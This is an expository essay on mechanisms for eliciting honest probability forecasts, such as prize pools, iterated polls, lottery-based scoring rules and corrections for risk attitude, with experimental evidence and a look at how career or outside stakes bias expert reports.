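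Beating the official forecast also doesn't show that the prize pool was responsible. Intel might have done as well by averaging private estimates from the same people, and the same doubt applies to Hewlett-Packard's trial with memory chips. The working paper offers a theoretical explanation for the mechanism's success based on a symmetric game, in which players have the same options and payments and differ at most in what they know. The model therefore doesn't cover a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast.

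The tickets did give Intel an estimate of how far sales might stray from the forecast, which a single official number does not provide. In the example above, a factory planner could read off a 10% chance that demand will exceed 1.1 million chips. Jay Hopman of Intel described this use in a May 2007 article on managing demand risk with forecasting markets, published in the company's technology journal. *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, a Midas Oracle blog post on the article, warns that Hopman writes "prediction markets" 15 times although Intel's tool was another kind of mechanism. People who cite Intel as a success for prediction markets may therefore be referring to this system, in which nobody traded.

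### Too many tickets on unlikely outcomes

Racetrack bets, read as probabilities, are well known to overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes. According to *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018), a dollar bet on an American horse at even odds returns 85 cents on average, while a dollar on a 30-to-1 outsider returns 63 cents. The outsider wins about 2% of the time, and relative to its chance of winning, bettors put about a third more money on it than on the even-odds horse.

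Economists disagree about the cause of the favorite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers, in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, compare two explanations, that gamblers enjoy risk and that they misjudge probabilities. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* attributes the bias to the track, which deceives uninformed bettors and then profits from its cut of the bets that better-informed people place against them. An organiser who forecasts sales or disasters needs to know which account is right. If people misjudge small chances, a better payment rule won't help much, but if the bias comes from the betting process, redesigning that process might remove it.

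Laboratory tests favour the second possibility, though less clearly than the experimenters claim. In *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, Plott, Wit and Yang (2003) found that bets pooled some of what the participants knew, but that bluffing and waiting limited this. A bettor who moves early reveals her information to competitors and can't take the bet back, so she has reason to wait until the last second, when nobody has time to learn from her. In the harder of their two environments, a model in which people used only their private information predicted the betting better than one in which they had learned from everybody.

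In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) changed the rules to deal with both problems. Undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology bet on which of six letters was the secret one. Each student privately saw three draws from an urn of 15 balls, where five balls bore the secret letter and two bore each of the other letters. A student who saw the same letter three times should give it a 76% chance, and one who saw three different letters should give each of them 24%.

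The first change made waiting expensive. The price of a ticket rose from 90 francs to 210 over the two minutes of betting, so a typical student could buy 50 tickets at the start or 21 at the end. The second change was to run some rounds twice. After the first round, the experimenters kept the secret letter hidden and opened a new round with the same evidence and a separate pot, so that people could bet again knowing how everyone had bet.

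| Letter's rank by tickets | Share of tickets, first betting | How often it won (90 rounds) | Share of tickets, repeat betting | How often it won (42 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| 2nd | 17.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 3rd | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 4th | 5.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5th | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 6th | 2.1% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

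The students were clearly learning from each other. If each had placed all her tickets on the letter her own draws made most likely, the leading letter would have attracted, on average, less than half the tickets in a group of ten. It attracted 63%, and then 73% in the repeats. Axelrod and colleagues calculate that the odds predicted winners better than about 96% of the students could have alone. The odds still fell well short of the group's combined information. In the rounds that were not repeated, they favoured the right letter 71% of the time, while pooling all the draws would have identified it 98% of the time.

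In the first betting, the three least popular letters took 10.4% of the tickets but won only 3.3% of the rounds. In the repeats, their share of the tickets fell to 6%. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, and Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from unsettled betting and not from human psychology. The fall supports their view, because people with fixed misperceptions would have made the same mistake twice. But the three letters won none of the 42 repeats. If 6% had been the right share, the chance of that would have been 7%, so the bias may have shrunk without disappearing.

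These experiments can't show how the format behaves at probabilities below 1%, where 42 rounds would be expected to produce no wins. In principle, a prize pool should work better there than the Hewlett-Packard chart, because nobody has to place a ticket on every outcome. If 20 people have 100 tickets each and share a $1,000 pool, an event with a 0.1% chance should get two of the 2,000 tickets. But if each person idly places one ticket on it, the group's probability becomes 1%, ten times too high. The average ticket is worth 50 cents and a ticket on this event is worth 5 cents, so the mistake costs each person only 45 cents.

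A participant who wants the figure to be high can do much more than that. Putting all 100 of her tickets on the event keeps the group's probability at 5% or above, whatever the other nineteen do, and costs her about $49 in expected winnings. Someone who wants the figure to be low can only withhold her own tickets, which makes no difference if her colleagues have already placed enough of theirs. So when the true chance is tiny, this kind of pool is much easier to push up than down.

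### Opening weekends in Australia

*Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues* (2018) reports field tests on films opening in Australia, in which participants had to rely largely on intuition. One mechanism was based on pari-mutuel betting and the other on guessing other people's guesses. Except for very small films, the probability distributions from the pari-mutuel mechanism were statistically indistinguishable from the actual revenues.

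This result concerns the whole distribution, so it bears more directly on probabilities than Intel's success rate does. One film's earnings can't show whether its forecast distribution was right. Over many films, though, about a tenth should earn less than their forecast 10th percentile, about half should earn less than their forecast median, and so on. Passing this test shows that the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their stated probabilities implied. Vague forecasts can also pass, so the test doesn't show that the forecasts were precise.

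The exception for very small films may come from the surplus of tickets on unlikely outcomes. When a film is going to earn almost nothing, misplaced tickets can only be on outcomes that are too high, and no tickets on lower outcomes offset them. This is a guess, but if it is right, the format would have the same problem with rare events, whose true probability is also close to zero.

### Groups of three and the iterated poll

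Expert groups are often smaller than the ones in these tests. The laboratory comparison published as *Prediction Markets* included groups as small as three, and an earlier presentation, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008), gives the detailed results. Students forecast coin flips using four formats. The first three were a conventional trading market, pari-mutuel betting, and a market scoring rule, in which the group has one public forecast that anyone may change, and each person gains or loses according to whether her change improved it.

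The fourth format was an iterated poll. Each student stated a probability for every outcome, saw the group's average, and answered again, for five rounds in all. Everyone then received the same payment, the logarithmic score of the final average measured against equal odds. The students therefore had no reason to hide evidence from each other, and a student earned more when a colleague knew more than she did.

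In the simple problem, the experimenters picked one of two coins, which came up heads 20% or 40% of the time. Each student saw a few flips and the group forecast the next one. The complex problem had three coins in an unknown order and so eight possible results, and two of the coins differed only in how their flips were correlated with the third. Healy and colleagues measured how far each final forecast was from the answer that all the evidence together would support:

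| Format | Average error, two outcomes | Average error, eight outcomes | Periods with no bets, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading market | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0 of 32 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 9 of 32 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0 of 32 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 0 of 32 |

The market and the poll did equally well with two outcomes, but with eight the market's error was two-thirds larger than the poll's, partly because three people were trying to trade eight securities and concentrated on a few of them. The market also had the largest error of any format on the probability of three tails, even though anyone could have worked it out in advance, since it was 32% whatever the order of the coins.

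In the pari-mutuel groups, sometimes nobody bet. When the pot contains only the players' own money, one person's gain is another's loss, so a student who sees someone eager to bet may suspect that he knows more than she does and decline to bet. An employer can avoid this by paying for the prize and giving the tickets away, since a free ticket is worthless until its owner places it. But free tickets don't prevent bluffing. Healy and colleagues counted 12 participants in the pari-mutuel format who first moved the forecast away from the right answer and later back toward it, compared with 14 in the trading market and three in the poll.

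Averaging also protected the poll from careless answers. In the complex problem, the last individual report was worse than average in 21 of the 32 periods, compared with only eight for the group's final average. The poll was the most accurate format, but it still performed poorly. Someone who understood the coins would have beaten it in about two-thirds of the periods without seeing any flips, and the trading market in every period. The results also come from only four groups per format in each problem, and the poll's lead over the market scoring rule was small enough that it could be luck.

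Other comparisons have favoured markets. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave participants different parts of the information needed to value an asset, and found that prices from continuous trading clearly beat the mean and median of individual forecasts. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events, and market prices were again more accurate than the simple mean of polled forecasts. But a poll's organiser can improve on the simple mean by giving more weight to recent answers and to people with good records. In both studies, poll participants also answered for themselves or competed on their own scores, whereas the students in Healy's poll shared one payment and revised their answers together.

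For a dozen experts and a complicated question, repeated polling with a shared payment looks at least as promising as a prize pool, and it is easier to explain. But it suits people who care only about the payment, as the students did. If an expert with a job or a grant at stake pulled the average away from the truth, she would lose no more of the payment than her colleagues, and only she would benefit.

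## Payment schemes that remove or measure risk tolerance

Prize pools and shared polls do nothing about each person's caution, and Hewlett-Packard's market-based exponent doesn't separate caution from trading skill. An organiser can address caution more directly by paying in a form that gives a cautious expert no reason to shade, or by measuring how far each expert strays on questions where the right answer is known and then reversing that error in their other answers.

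Suppose an organiser pays a quadratic score in dollars. An expert who reports a probability r receives $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the event happens and $100 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 10%, an honest report earns her $19 or $99, for an average of $91. But suppose she values a payment by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. Her best report is then about 16.6%, which earns her $30 or $97. This lowers her average payment by 44 cents but raises her worst payment by more than $11.

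The same expert exaggerates more, in proportion, the rarer the event:

| Belief | Best report | Report divided by belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 26.3% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 16.6% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |

The square root is a strong assumption for sums like these. An expert who sees the payment as a small addition to her savings would shade her report much less. But an organiser can't tell from a report of 3.6% which kind of expert gave it.

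### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, replace the sliding payment with one fixed prize. The expert reports a probability r for the event. Once the outcome is known, the organiser calculates her squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it didn't, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The expert wins the prize if her error is below that number. Otherwise she gets nothing, or a smaller sum that the organiser fixed in advance.

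An expert who reports 10% has a squared error of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her chance of winning the prize is 19% in the first case and 99% in the second. These are the dollar figures from the earlier example, turned into percentages.

Caution mattered in that example because it affected how she compared $30 with $19 and $97. Now she can only end up with the prize or without it. If winning is worth U to her and losing is worth V, her expected utility is V + P(U − V), where P is her overall chance of winning. Whatever U and V are, she does best by making P as large as possible, provided she would rather win than lose. If she believes the event has probability q:

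P = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = q. The square-root expert has a 91% chance of the prize if she honestly reports 10%, and 90.6% if she reports 16.6%.

Hossain and Okui trace the idea to a 1979 suggestion by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf that experimenters pay people in lottery tickets. Sandroni and Shmaya state the general principle of paying the larger of two rewards with a probability proportional to a proper score. They also apply it to the Bayesian truth serum, which pays for opinions that can't be checked against an outcome. A logarithmic score is harder to convert into a probability because it can be minus infinity. The organiser would first have to set the lowest probability that an expert may report.

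The proof holds for any expert who always prefers a higher overall chance of the prize, even if she doesn't maximise expected utility. But she has to work out that chance by combining her own uncertainty about the event with the organiser's random draw.

She also has little reason to report precisely, because small misreports reduce her expected payment as little here as under other proper rules. If she believes 0.1% and reports 1%, her chance of winning falls by 0.008 percentage points, an expected loss of 8 cents on a $1,000 prize.

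### Experiments on the lottery payment

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students reported the probability that a ball drawn from an urn would be a certain colour. The experimenters told them the exact mix of balls, so the honest answer was known. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid report under the lottery rule and one under the ordinary quadratic rule.

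The average squared error, in percentage points, was 106 under the lottery rule and 170 under the quadratic rule. The square roots of these averages are 10.3 and 13.0, so the typical error was less than three points smaller under the lottery rule. In their working paper, Hossain and Okui overstate the gain by taking the square root of the difference between the averages and concluding that reports were 8 points closer to the truth.

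The improvement was mostly at low probabilities. The lines that Hossain and Okui fitted to the answers imply that students reported about 17% for a true chance of 10% under the quadratic rule, and about 12% under the lottery rule. For a true chance of 90%, the fitted reports were 84% and 85%. Under the quadratic rule, more cautious students gave answers that varied less with the true chance, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07). Under the lottery rule, their caution made no visible difference. In a near replication, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, tested each rule on a separate group and found that the results held.

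These experiments compared two payment rules, so they don't show whether people answer honestly because of the payment. Danz and colleagues tested this by keeping the lottery rule fixed and changing what they told students about it. Students who were told about their incentives were less truthful. About 60 University of Pittsburgh students saw each version. A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, such as two in ten. For the first guess in each round, an honest student only had to repeat that number.

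| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances on screen for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accurate answers give the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

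Danz and colleagues told all four groups that accurate answers gave them the best chance of winning. But only 15% of the students with full details were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those with none. In another version, students started without the details but saw their winning chances after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

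The students seem to have been hedging. An answer of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer chose, and several students mentioned that figure when they explained their choices. To check that the payments caused this, Danz and colleagues offered 162 other students the same pairs of winning chances without asking for a probability. When the first of each pair had a 20% chance of counting, 51% of the students picked a pair more even than the best one, and 20% picked a more lopsided one.

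How cautiously a student chose between ordinary gambles did not predict how often she misreported or whether her reports leaned toward 50%. The calculator reduced false reports, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two stages of chance. Danz and colleagues estimate that this difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the false reports on chances other than 50%, and that another 37% come from some other feature of the incentives. The rest occurred even when students were given no payment details.

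Students can repeat a number from the screen without thinking, so this is a weak test of honesty. Each student also made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn, with no number to copy. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, students given full payment details answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students not given those details.

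The stated chances ran from 20% to 80%, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about rare events. There are two reasons to expect worse results for them. The pull toward the middle was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%. Also, an expert who believes 1% but reports 11% raises her chance of the prize from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it by only about one point if it doesn't.

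Flattened answers can also hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues had 147 students in California compete at adding numbers and then state their chance of having come first. Without payment details, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. An organiser who gives experts the payment details could similarly conclude that optimists and pessimists nearly agree when they don't.

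Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias toward the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it adds no new participants. False reports were also common when Danz and colleagues ran the plain quadratic rule online, at 39.2% with payment details and 25.6% without. On those figures, paying in chances of a prize was no improvement over paying in money.

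### Correcting answers with known odds

If people flatten their answers for reasons other than their attitude to gambles, it may be better to measure the flattening. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, keep the ordinary quadratic payment and correct the answers afterward. The organiser first asks each person about many events with known odds, such as rolls of dice, and records the answers. The organiser then asks about the events that matter, under the same payment rule, and uses the first set of answers to correct the second. The study's instructions give an example of an event without known odds, which is whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

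The expert with square-root preferences would answer the known-odds questions like this:

| Known chance | Her report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 21.7% |
| 20% | 26.3% |

Suppose she reports a 19% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt. That is a little under halfway from 16.6% to 21.7%, so the organiser moves the same fraction of the way from 10% to 15% and estimates her true belief at about 12.4%. The exact answer for someone with her preferences is 12.3%. The organiser does not need to know that she values money by its square root, and would make the same correction if she were hedging for some other reason. The method also corrects for people's tendency to overweight small chances when they gamble, which an adjustment for caution alone would miss.

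The correction assumes that she treats bets on the supplier as she treats bets on the dice. Hossain and Okui object that her attitude to risk may change with the context, which would make the correction less accurate. Many people also dislike betting when they don't know the odds, and bets on dice, whose odds are known, can't measure that dislike. Offerman and colleagues would want to measure it, since they present their method partly as a tool for studying such attitudes, but an organiser who only wants a probability can't easily separate it from the expert's belief.

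A more awkward problem arises if the expert recognises the known-odds questions as a test. The easiest answer to "what is the chance of rolling a one on a ten-sided die?" is 10%, and an expert who gives that answer but hedges on the supplier will appear to need no correction.

People are also inconsistent, so the organiser needs enough questions to average out the noise. If someone answers 50% to everything between 40% and 60%, the organiser cannot tell her beliefs within that range apart. Small probabilities are even harder to correct. For the square-root expert, reports of 2%, 3% and 4% correspond to beliefs of about 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.2%, so rounding to whole percentages can change the corrected figure by half. To correct estimates below 1%, an organiser would need known-odds questions in that range and an expert willing to answer in fractions of a percent.

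An organiser could instead estimate an expert's attitude to risk from choices between lotteries, as Bland did for his football tips. But his estimate was so imprecise that a tip of 17% could reflect a belief anywhere from about 5% to 21% (a 95% range, assuming roughly bell-shaped uncertainty). Bland also points out that how much he should shade his tips depends on his position in the competition. If he only wants to win, he should play safe when he is ahead and gamble when he is behind, and neither a lottery questionnaire nor dice questions will detect this.

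### Detecting the direction of a misreport

The lottery payment still fails if the prize is worth more to the expert when the event happens than when it doesn't, as it may be for someone with a stake in the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that one extra choice can reveal whether she shaded her answer up or down.

Suppose a Democrat reports the probability that her party's candidate will win an election. The organiser needs an action that would make a win even slightly more likely, and Tsakas suggests a donation to the campaign. The organiser then offers her two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both a prize for her and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. If she prefers the first, her report was above her belief, and if she prefers the second, it was below. If she is indifferent,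 her report was truthful.

To see why, let k be the value of the prize to her if the candidate wins, divided by its value if he loses. Under the lottery payment, her best report r satisfies:

r ÷ (1 − r) = k × q ÷ (1 − q)

She therefore reports too high a figure exactly when k is above 1. Both coins give the donation a 50% chance, so her choice between them can't help the candidate. It only determines whether she receives her prize together with the donation, when he is more likely to win, or without it. She wants them together exactly when the prize is worth more to her if he wins, which is again when k is above 1.

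The proof requires that the coin is exactly fair, that the donation's effect is in a known direction, and that the donation matters to her only through its effect on the election. For a question about AI catastrophe, the organiser could offer to fund safety research. This should lower the probability, so the two choices would have the opposite interpretations. But a safety researcher might gain from the funding herself. The organiser also has to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, and make the donation only if the coin-toss task is selected. Otherwise she might change her first report in anticipation of the donation.

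Tsakas gives a proof but no experiment. The method shows the direction of a misreport but not its size, so it can't be used to correct a forecast. It also assumes that people maximise their chance of the prize, which Danz's students mostly did not. A student who moves from 20% toward 50% to hedge may value the prize equally in both cases, and her coin choice would then reveal nothing. Nor would it reveal anything about an expert who shades her report because her employer will see it, since her gain doesn't come from the prize.

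### Choosing a scheme for a small panel

For a dozen busy experts with a few questions each, the lottery payment is better, mainly because it requires no separate measurement of risk tolerance. The organiser can tell them that reporting what they believe gives them the best chance of the prize, and give the full rule to anyone who wants it. Of the 60 Pittsburgh students who received only that assurance, one asked for the details. A larger share of the experts would probably ask, and a statistician could quickly work out the 75% guarantee herself.

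Danz and colleagues used a version of the rule that is easy to describe. The organiser draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the expert wins if her report is above the smaller number, and if it doesn't, she wins if her report is below the larger one. Her chances of winning are exactly the same as under the squared-error version. Students who received only this description and the assurance showed no significant pull toward the middle.

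The payment mostly rewards participation. With a $200 prize for one randomly chosen question, an honest expert who believes the probability is 10% receives $182 on average, and one who answers 50% to every question receives $150. A flat fee would be simpler, and the organiser might lose little by using one because the incentive for honesty is so weak.

Correcting experts' answers using questions with known odds takes much longer. Twenty practice questions at 30 seconds each would add ten minutes per expert, plus time to explain why they are being asked about dice. The correction makes more sense for a standing panel that forecasts every month, because the organiser can reuse the measurements as long as the payments stay the same. For a single meeting, two or three known-odds questions could serve as a check. If an expert answers 20% to a question whose answer is 10%, the organiser should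 talk to her about the payment before using her other answers.

When the organiser doesn't need an exact probability, Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether the expert's belief exceeds the figure on which the decision depends. If that figure is 30%, the organiser can offer her a choice between a prize if the event happens and a 30% chance of the same prize. If she believes the probability is 40%, choosing wrongly lowers her chance of winning by ten percentage points, whereas reporting 30% under the lottery rule lowers it by only one. She can also see which option is better without using a formula.

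## When the expert gains or loses by what she reports

Paying an expert in chances to win a prize can deal with her caution, but it doesn't remove her incentive to please an employer who prefers some forecasts to others. The best data on such employers come from stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. The actual earnings come out within months, and records show where each analyst works next.

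### Forecasts and careers

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They used a magazine's poll of fund managers to identify the ten most prestigious houses each year. They counted a move from a lesser house to one of these ten as a move up, and the reverse as a move down. They had no salary data, but the top houses paid much more.

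Each analyst received two scores covering three years. One measured how accurate her forecasts were compared with other analysts' forecasts for the same companies, and the other measured how often her forecasts were above the average of theirs. The comparisons allow for her experience, her employer, the year, and the number and type of companies she covered.

| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down (normally 7.8% a year) | Chance of moving up (normally 2.7% a year) |
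|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate 10% | 32% lower, but not statistically significant | 41% higher |
| Most optimistic 10%, at a given accuracy | 38% lower | 90% higher |
| Most pessimistic 10%, at a given accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy helped an analyst's career, and so did optimism. Hong and Kubik explain that optimistic forecasts help a brokerage house sell shares and win business from the companies concerned. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own house had brought to market, their risk of moving down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism, though the evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy also mattered less during the share boom of the late 1990s. Before 1996, being among the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's risk of moving down by about eight percentage points. From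 1996, it raised the risk by less than five points.

These results show which analysts got the better jobs, but not that anyone raised her forecasts to get one, since brokerage houses may just like to hire cheerful people. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* comes closer to showing deliberate shading, because it compares forecasts by the same people. Analysts who cover banks sometimes forecast the earnings of a bank that might later employ them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic. If they were simply cheerful, the same pattern should have appeared in their forecasts for banks that were unlikely to hire them, but it did not. The low final forecast may also be a favour to the bank, since it makes the bank's results look better when they arrive. The analysts who shaded most were also more likely to move to a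 bank with a higher reputation.

An organiser who marked down all of these analysts' forecasts would have made the last ones worse. Career concerns can also pull forecasts toward the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts than experienced analysts who were equally accurate. An inexperienced analyst with an unusual opinion therefore has a reason to keep it to herself.

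The evidence from inside companies is harder to interpret. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets where Google and Ford employees traded on their own companies' prospects. Google's markets were mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford's were on weekly car sales and on whether proposed features would appeal to focus groups. Prices were too optimistic at Google and in Ford's markets on features. When a feature divided Ford's employees, prices implied it had a reasonable chance, but such features seem never to have won enough support from the focus groups.

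People who worked on a Google project, together with their friends, made about 10% of the trades on it and tended to bet that it would succeed. They may have wanted management to think well of the project, or they may have believed in it. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, reports that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Mood seems to explain the second finding better than a wish to impress management, since a project team gains from looking good whether or not the share price is rising.

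Google's prizes were worth only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, but the optimistic bias in its market had disappeared by the end of the period studied. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made money at their expense. When people answer separately, nobody can profit by trading against a colleague's shaded answer.

Some employers also seem to punish bad news less than others. Google's traders had correctly bet that the company would keep failing to fill a particular senior executive post. After six quarters, another executive said at a company-wide meeting that they were "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". The audience laughed, and Google changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

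None of these studies compares named forecasts with anonymous ones from the same people, which would be the most direct test of how career concerns affect forecasts.

### A reporting stake under the logarithmic score

Suppose that an employee of an AI laboratory believes there is a 10% chance of a serious accident this year. An organiser pays her the logarithmic score at $100 a unit, plus a fixed fee. Her managers will see her answer, and every percentage point she reports costs her a little in bonuses or promotion prospects. Write q for her belief, r for her report and k for what she would lose by reporting 100% instead of zero, measured in units of the score. She wants to maximise:

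q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r) − kr

She does best by lowering her report until a further reduction would cost her as much in expected score as it saved her at work. At that point:

q = r + k × r(1 − r)

If k is 1, each percentage point she reports costs her $1, and her best report is 5.1%. Compared with an honest answer, that report saves her about $4.90 at work and costs her about $1.90 in expected score.

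Someone who gains from a high figure has the same equation with a minus sign before k. The table shows the best reports for both people when they believe 10%, and what happens if the organiser then applies a risk exponent of 1.5, the kind of correction that Hewlett-Packard used for caution:

| k | Stake per percentage point | Report if she loses by a high figure | After the exponent | Report if she gains by a high figure | After the exponent |
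|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 cents | 9.2% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| 1 | $1 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| 10 | $10 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 91.1% | 97.0% |

These sums are tiny compared with what a career is worth. An employee who stood to lose $10 for each point she reported would hardly notice the loss in her salary, yet she would report less than a tenth of the probability she believes.

The two people have equal and opposite stakes, but their reports don't average to the 10% they both believe. The average is 18% with $1 a point at stake and 46% with $10 a point. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for a misreport grows faster toward zero than toward the middle of the scale, so the employee shades her report down by less than the other person shades hers up. A panel with equal numbers of each would therefore overstate the risk of an event that both think unlikely.

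The exponent only pushes answers away from 50%. It lowers the employee's 5.1% to 1.2%, which is further from the truth. It improves the 31.6% only because that figure is too high and below 50%. It raises the 91.1%, which is already too high.

The employee in that example was risk-neutral, so she didn't need an exponent. But correcting for caution can make a report less accurate even when the exponent is exactly right. An employee whose true exponent is 1.5 would report about 19% if her career weren't affected. With $1 a point at stake, she reports about 12%, because her caution raises her report and her career concerns lower it. Applying the exponent removes only the effect of her caution, so it changes her report from two points too high to about 5%, which is five points too low.

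The organiser could work out her belief from her report if he knew k. A report of 5.1% comes from a belief of 5.1% if she has no stake, 10% if she loses $1 a point, and 54% if she loses $10 a point. But she is unlikely to tell him her stake, and may not know it herself.

The questioner could try to outbid the expert's employer. If she loses $10 for each percentage point she reports, he would have to raise the score from $100 a unit to about $17,000 to keep her within half a point of the truth. Her payment would then be about $38,000 lower if the accident happened than if it didn't, so even a fairly rich employee would shade her answer out of caution.

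The effect on an expert's career may not change by a fixed amount with each percentage point she reports. If she expects trouble only for reporting 5% or more, she can report just under 5% and lose about $2 in expected score. Avoiding even mild disapproval from her manager might be worth that loss.

### Stakes in the decision

Some experts care what somebody does because of their report, but not how the report itself looks. Wüthrich and colleagues analyse this case with the example of a city that asks 20 scientists about flood barriers. The city will spend between $30 million and $130 million, with each percentage point in the scientists' average probability of a severe flood within five years adding $1 million. It also has $5 million to pay them for their forecasts.

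One proposal is a version of the quadratic score that pays an expert who reports 90% about $124,600 if the flood comes and $49,600 if it doesn't. Suppose one expert owns land that loses $1 in value for every $1,000 the city spends on barriers. She then does best by reporting a probability six percentage points too low. This cuts the city's spending by $300,000, which saves her $300, while her expected payment falls by $150.

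A bigger budget would make her shade less, but no finite budget makes her stop. The value of her land rises in proportion to her misreport, whereas her expected payment falls with its square, so a small enough misreport always pays. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this is true of every payment scheme that would be honest without outside stakes. The city may even use a different rule for turning reports into spending from the one it would use if it knew the experts' beliefs, and this won't save it either. For small stakes, there are always some beliefs for which the experts shift the decision by at least roughly:

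(1 ÷ 16) × (total outside stakes ÷ budget) × sensitivity of the decision

Sensitivity measures how much the decision moves as experts change their beliefs one after another. If spending follows the average of n beliefs and changes by ℓ as that average goes from zero to 100%, sensitivity is about ℓ² ÷ n, ignoring a factor that grows slowly with n. ℓ is squared because a steeper rule gives the landowner more reason to misreport and also makes each point of misreporting more harmful.

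A gradual rule is much safer than an all-or-nothing one, if the decision allows one. If the city builds a $100 million barrier when the average passes some threshold and nothing otherwise, the bound is a sixteenth of that amount, or $6.25 million, no matter how small the stakes or how large the budget.

Wüthrich and colleagues propose adaptive payment, a scheme that gives experts the strongest incentives where their reports most affect the decision. It spreads half of the incentive evenly across all possible reports and applies the other half only where the decision changes with the report. In the flood example the decision responds equally everywhere, so the scheme is a quadratic score. If the city would instead change its plans only for estimates between 20% and 40%, misreporting in that range would cost an expert three times as much as under an even spread, and misreporting elsewhere would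 cost half as much. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no scheme can do much better for decisions that rise in a straight line between two limits.

The result is more hopeful when the outside stake is a bribe. A construction company that makes a 5% profit on the barriers might promise an expert a share of whatever the city spends. Unlike the landowner, whose stake comes with her land, the company has to pay for the stake it creates, so the city only needs to make bribery unprofitable. In the flood example, a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough. That is an absurd $100 million with one expert, but $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100.

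To illustrate the scheme, Wüthrich and colleagues simulated a lender using data from their 2021 study in four Ugandan villages. They had asked villagers how likely each of their neighbours was to repay a loan, and had lent about $80 to each of 79 farmers, 85% of whom repaid in full. The simulated lender earns 20% on a loan that is repaid and loses all of one that isn't. It lends more to people whose neighbours trust them, and pays the neighbours enough to make bribes of up to 10% of the loan unprofitable.

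| Lending policy | Average return on money lent |
|---|---|
| Lend the full amount to everyone | 2.0% |
| Use 10 neighbours' reports per borrower | 1.9% |
| Use 500 neighbours' reports per borrower | 5.0% |
| Use 1,000 neighbours' reports per borrower | 5.7% |

With a decision rule that reacted less strongly to the reports, ten neighbours were enough to do better than lending to everyone. But the simulation assumes that neighbours report honestly, as the theorem predicts, so it tests only how much honest reports would be worth to a lender. The Ugandan study itself did not use adaptive payment. The best results also rely on huge numbers of neighbours. By the paper's formula, 500 neighbours would share a total budget of a little over $1 on an $80 loan, or roughly a fifth of a cent each. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that experts who earn too little may not bother to think.

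### Stakes in the report itself

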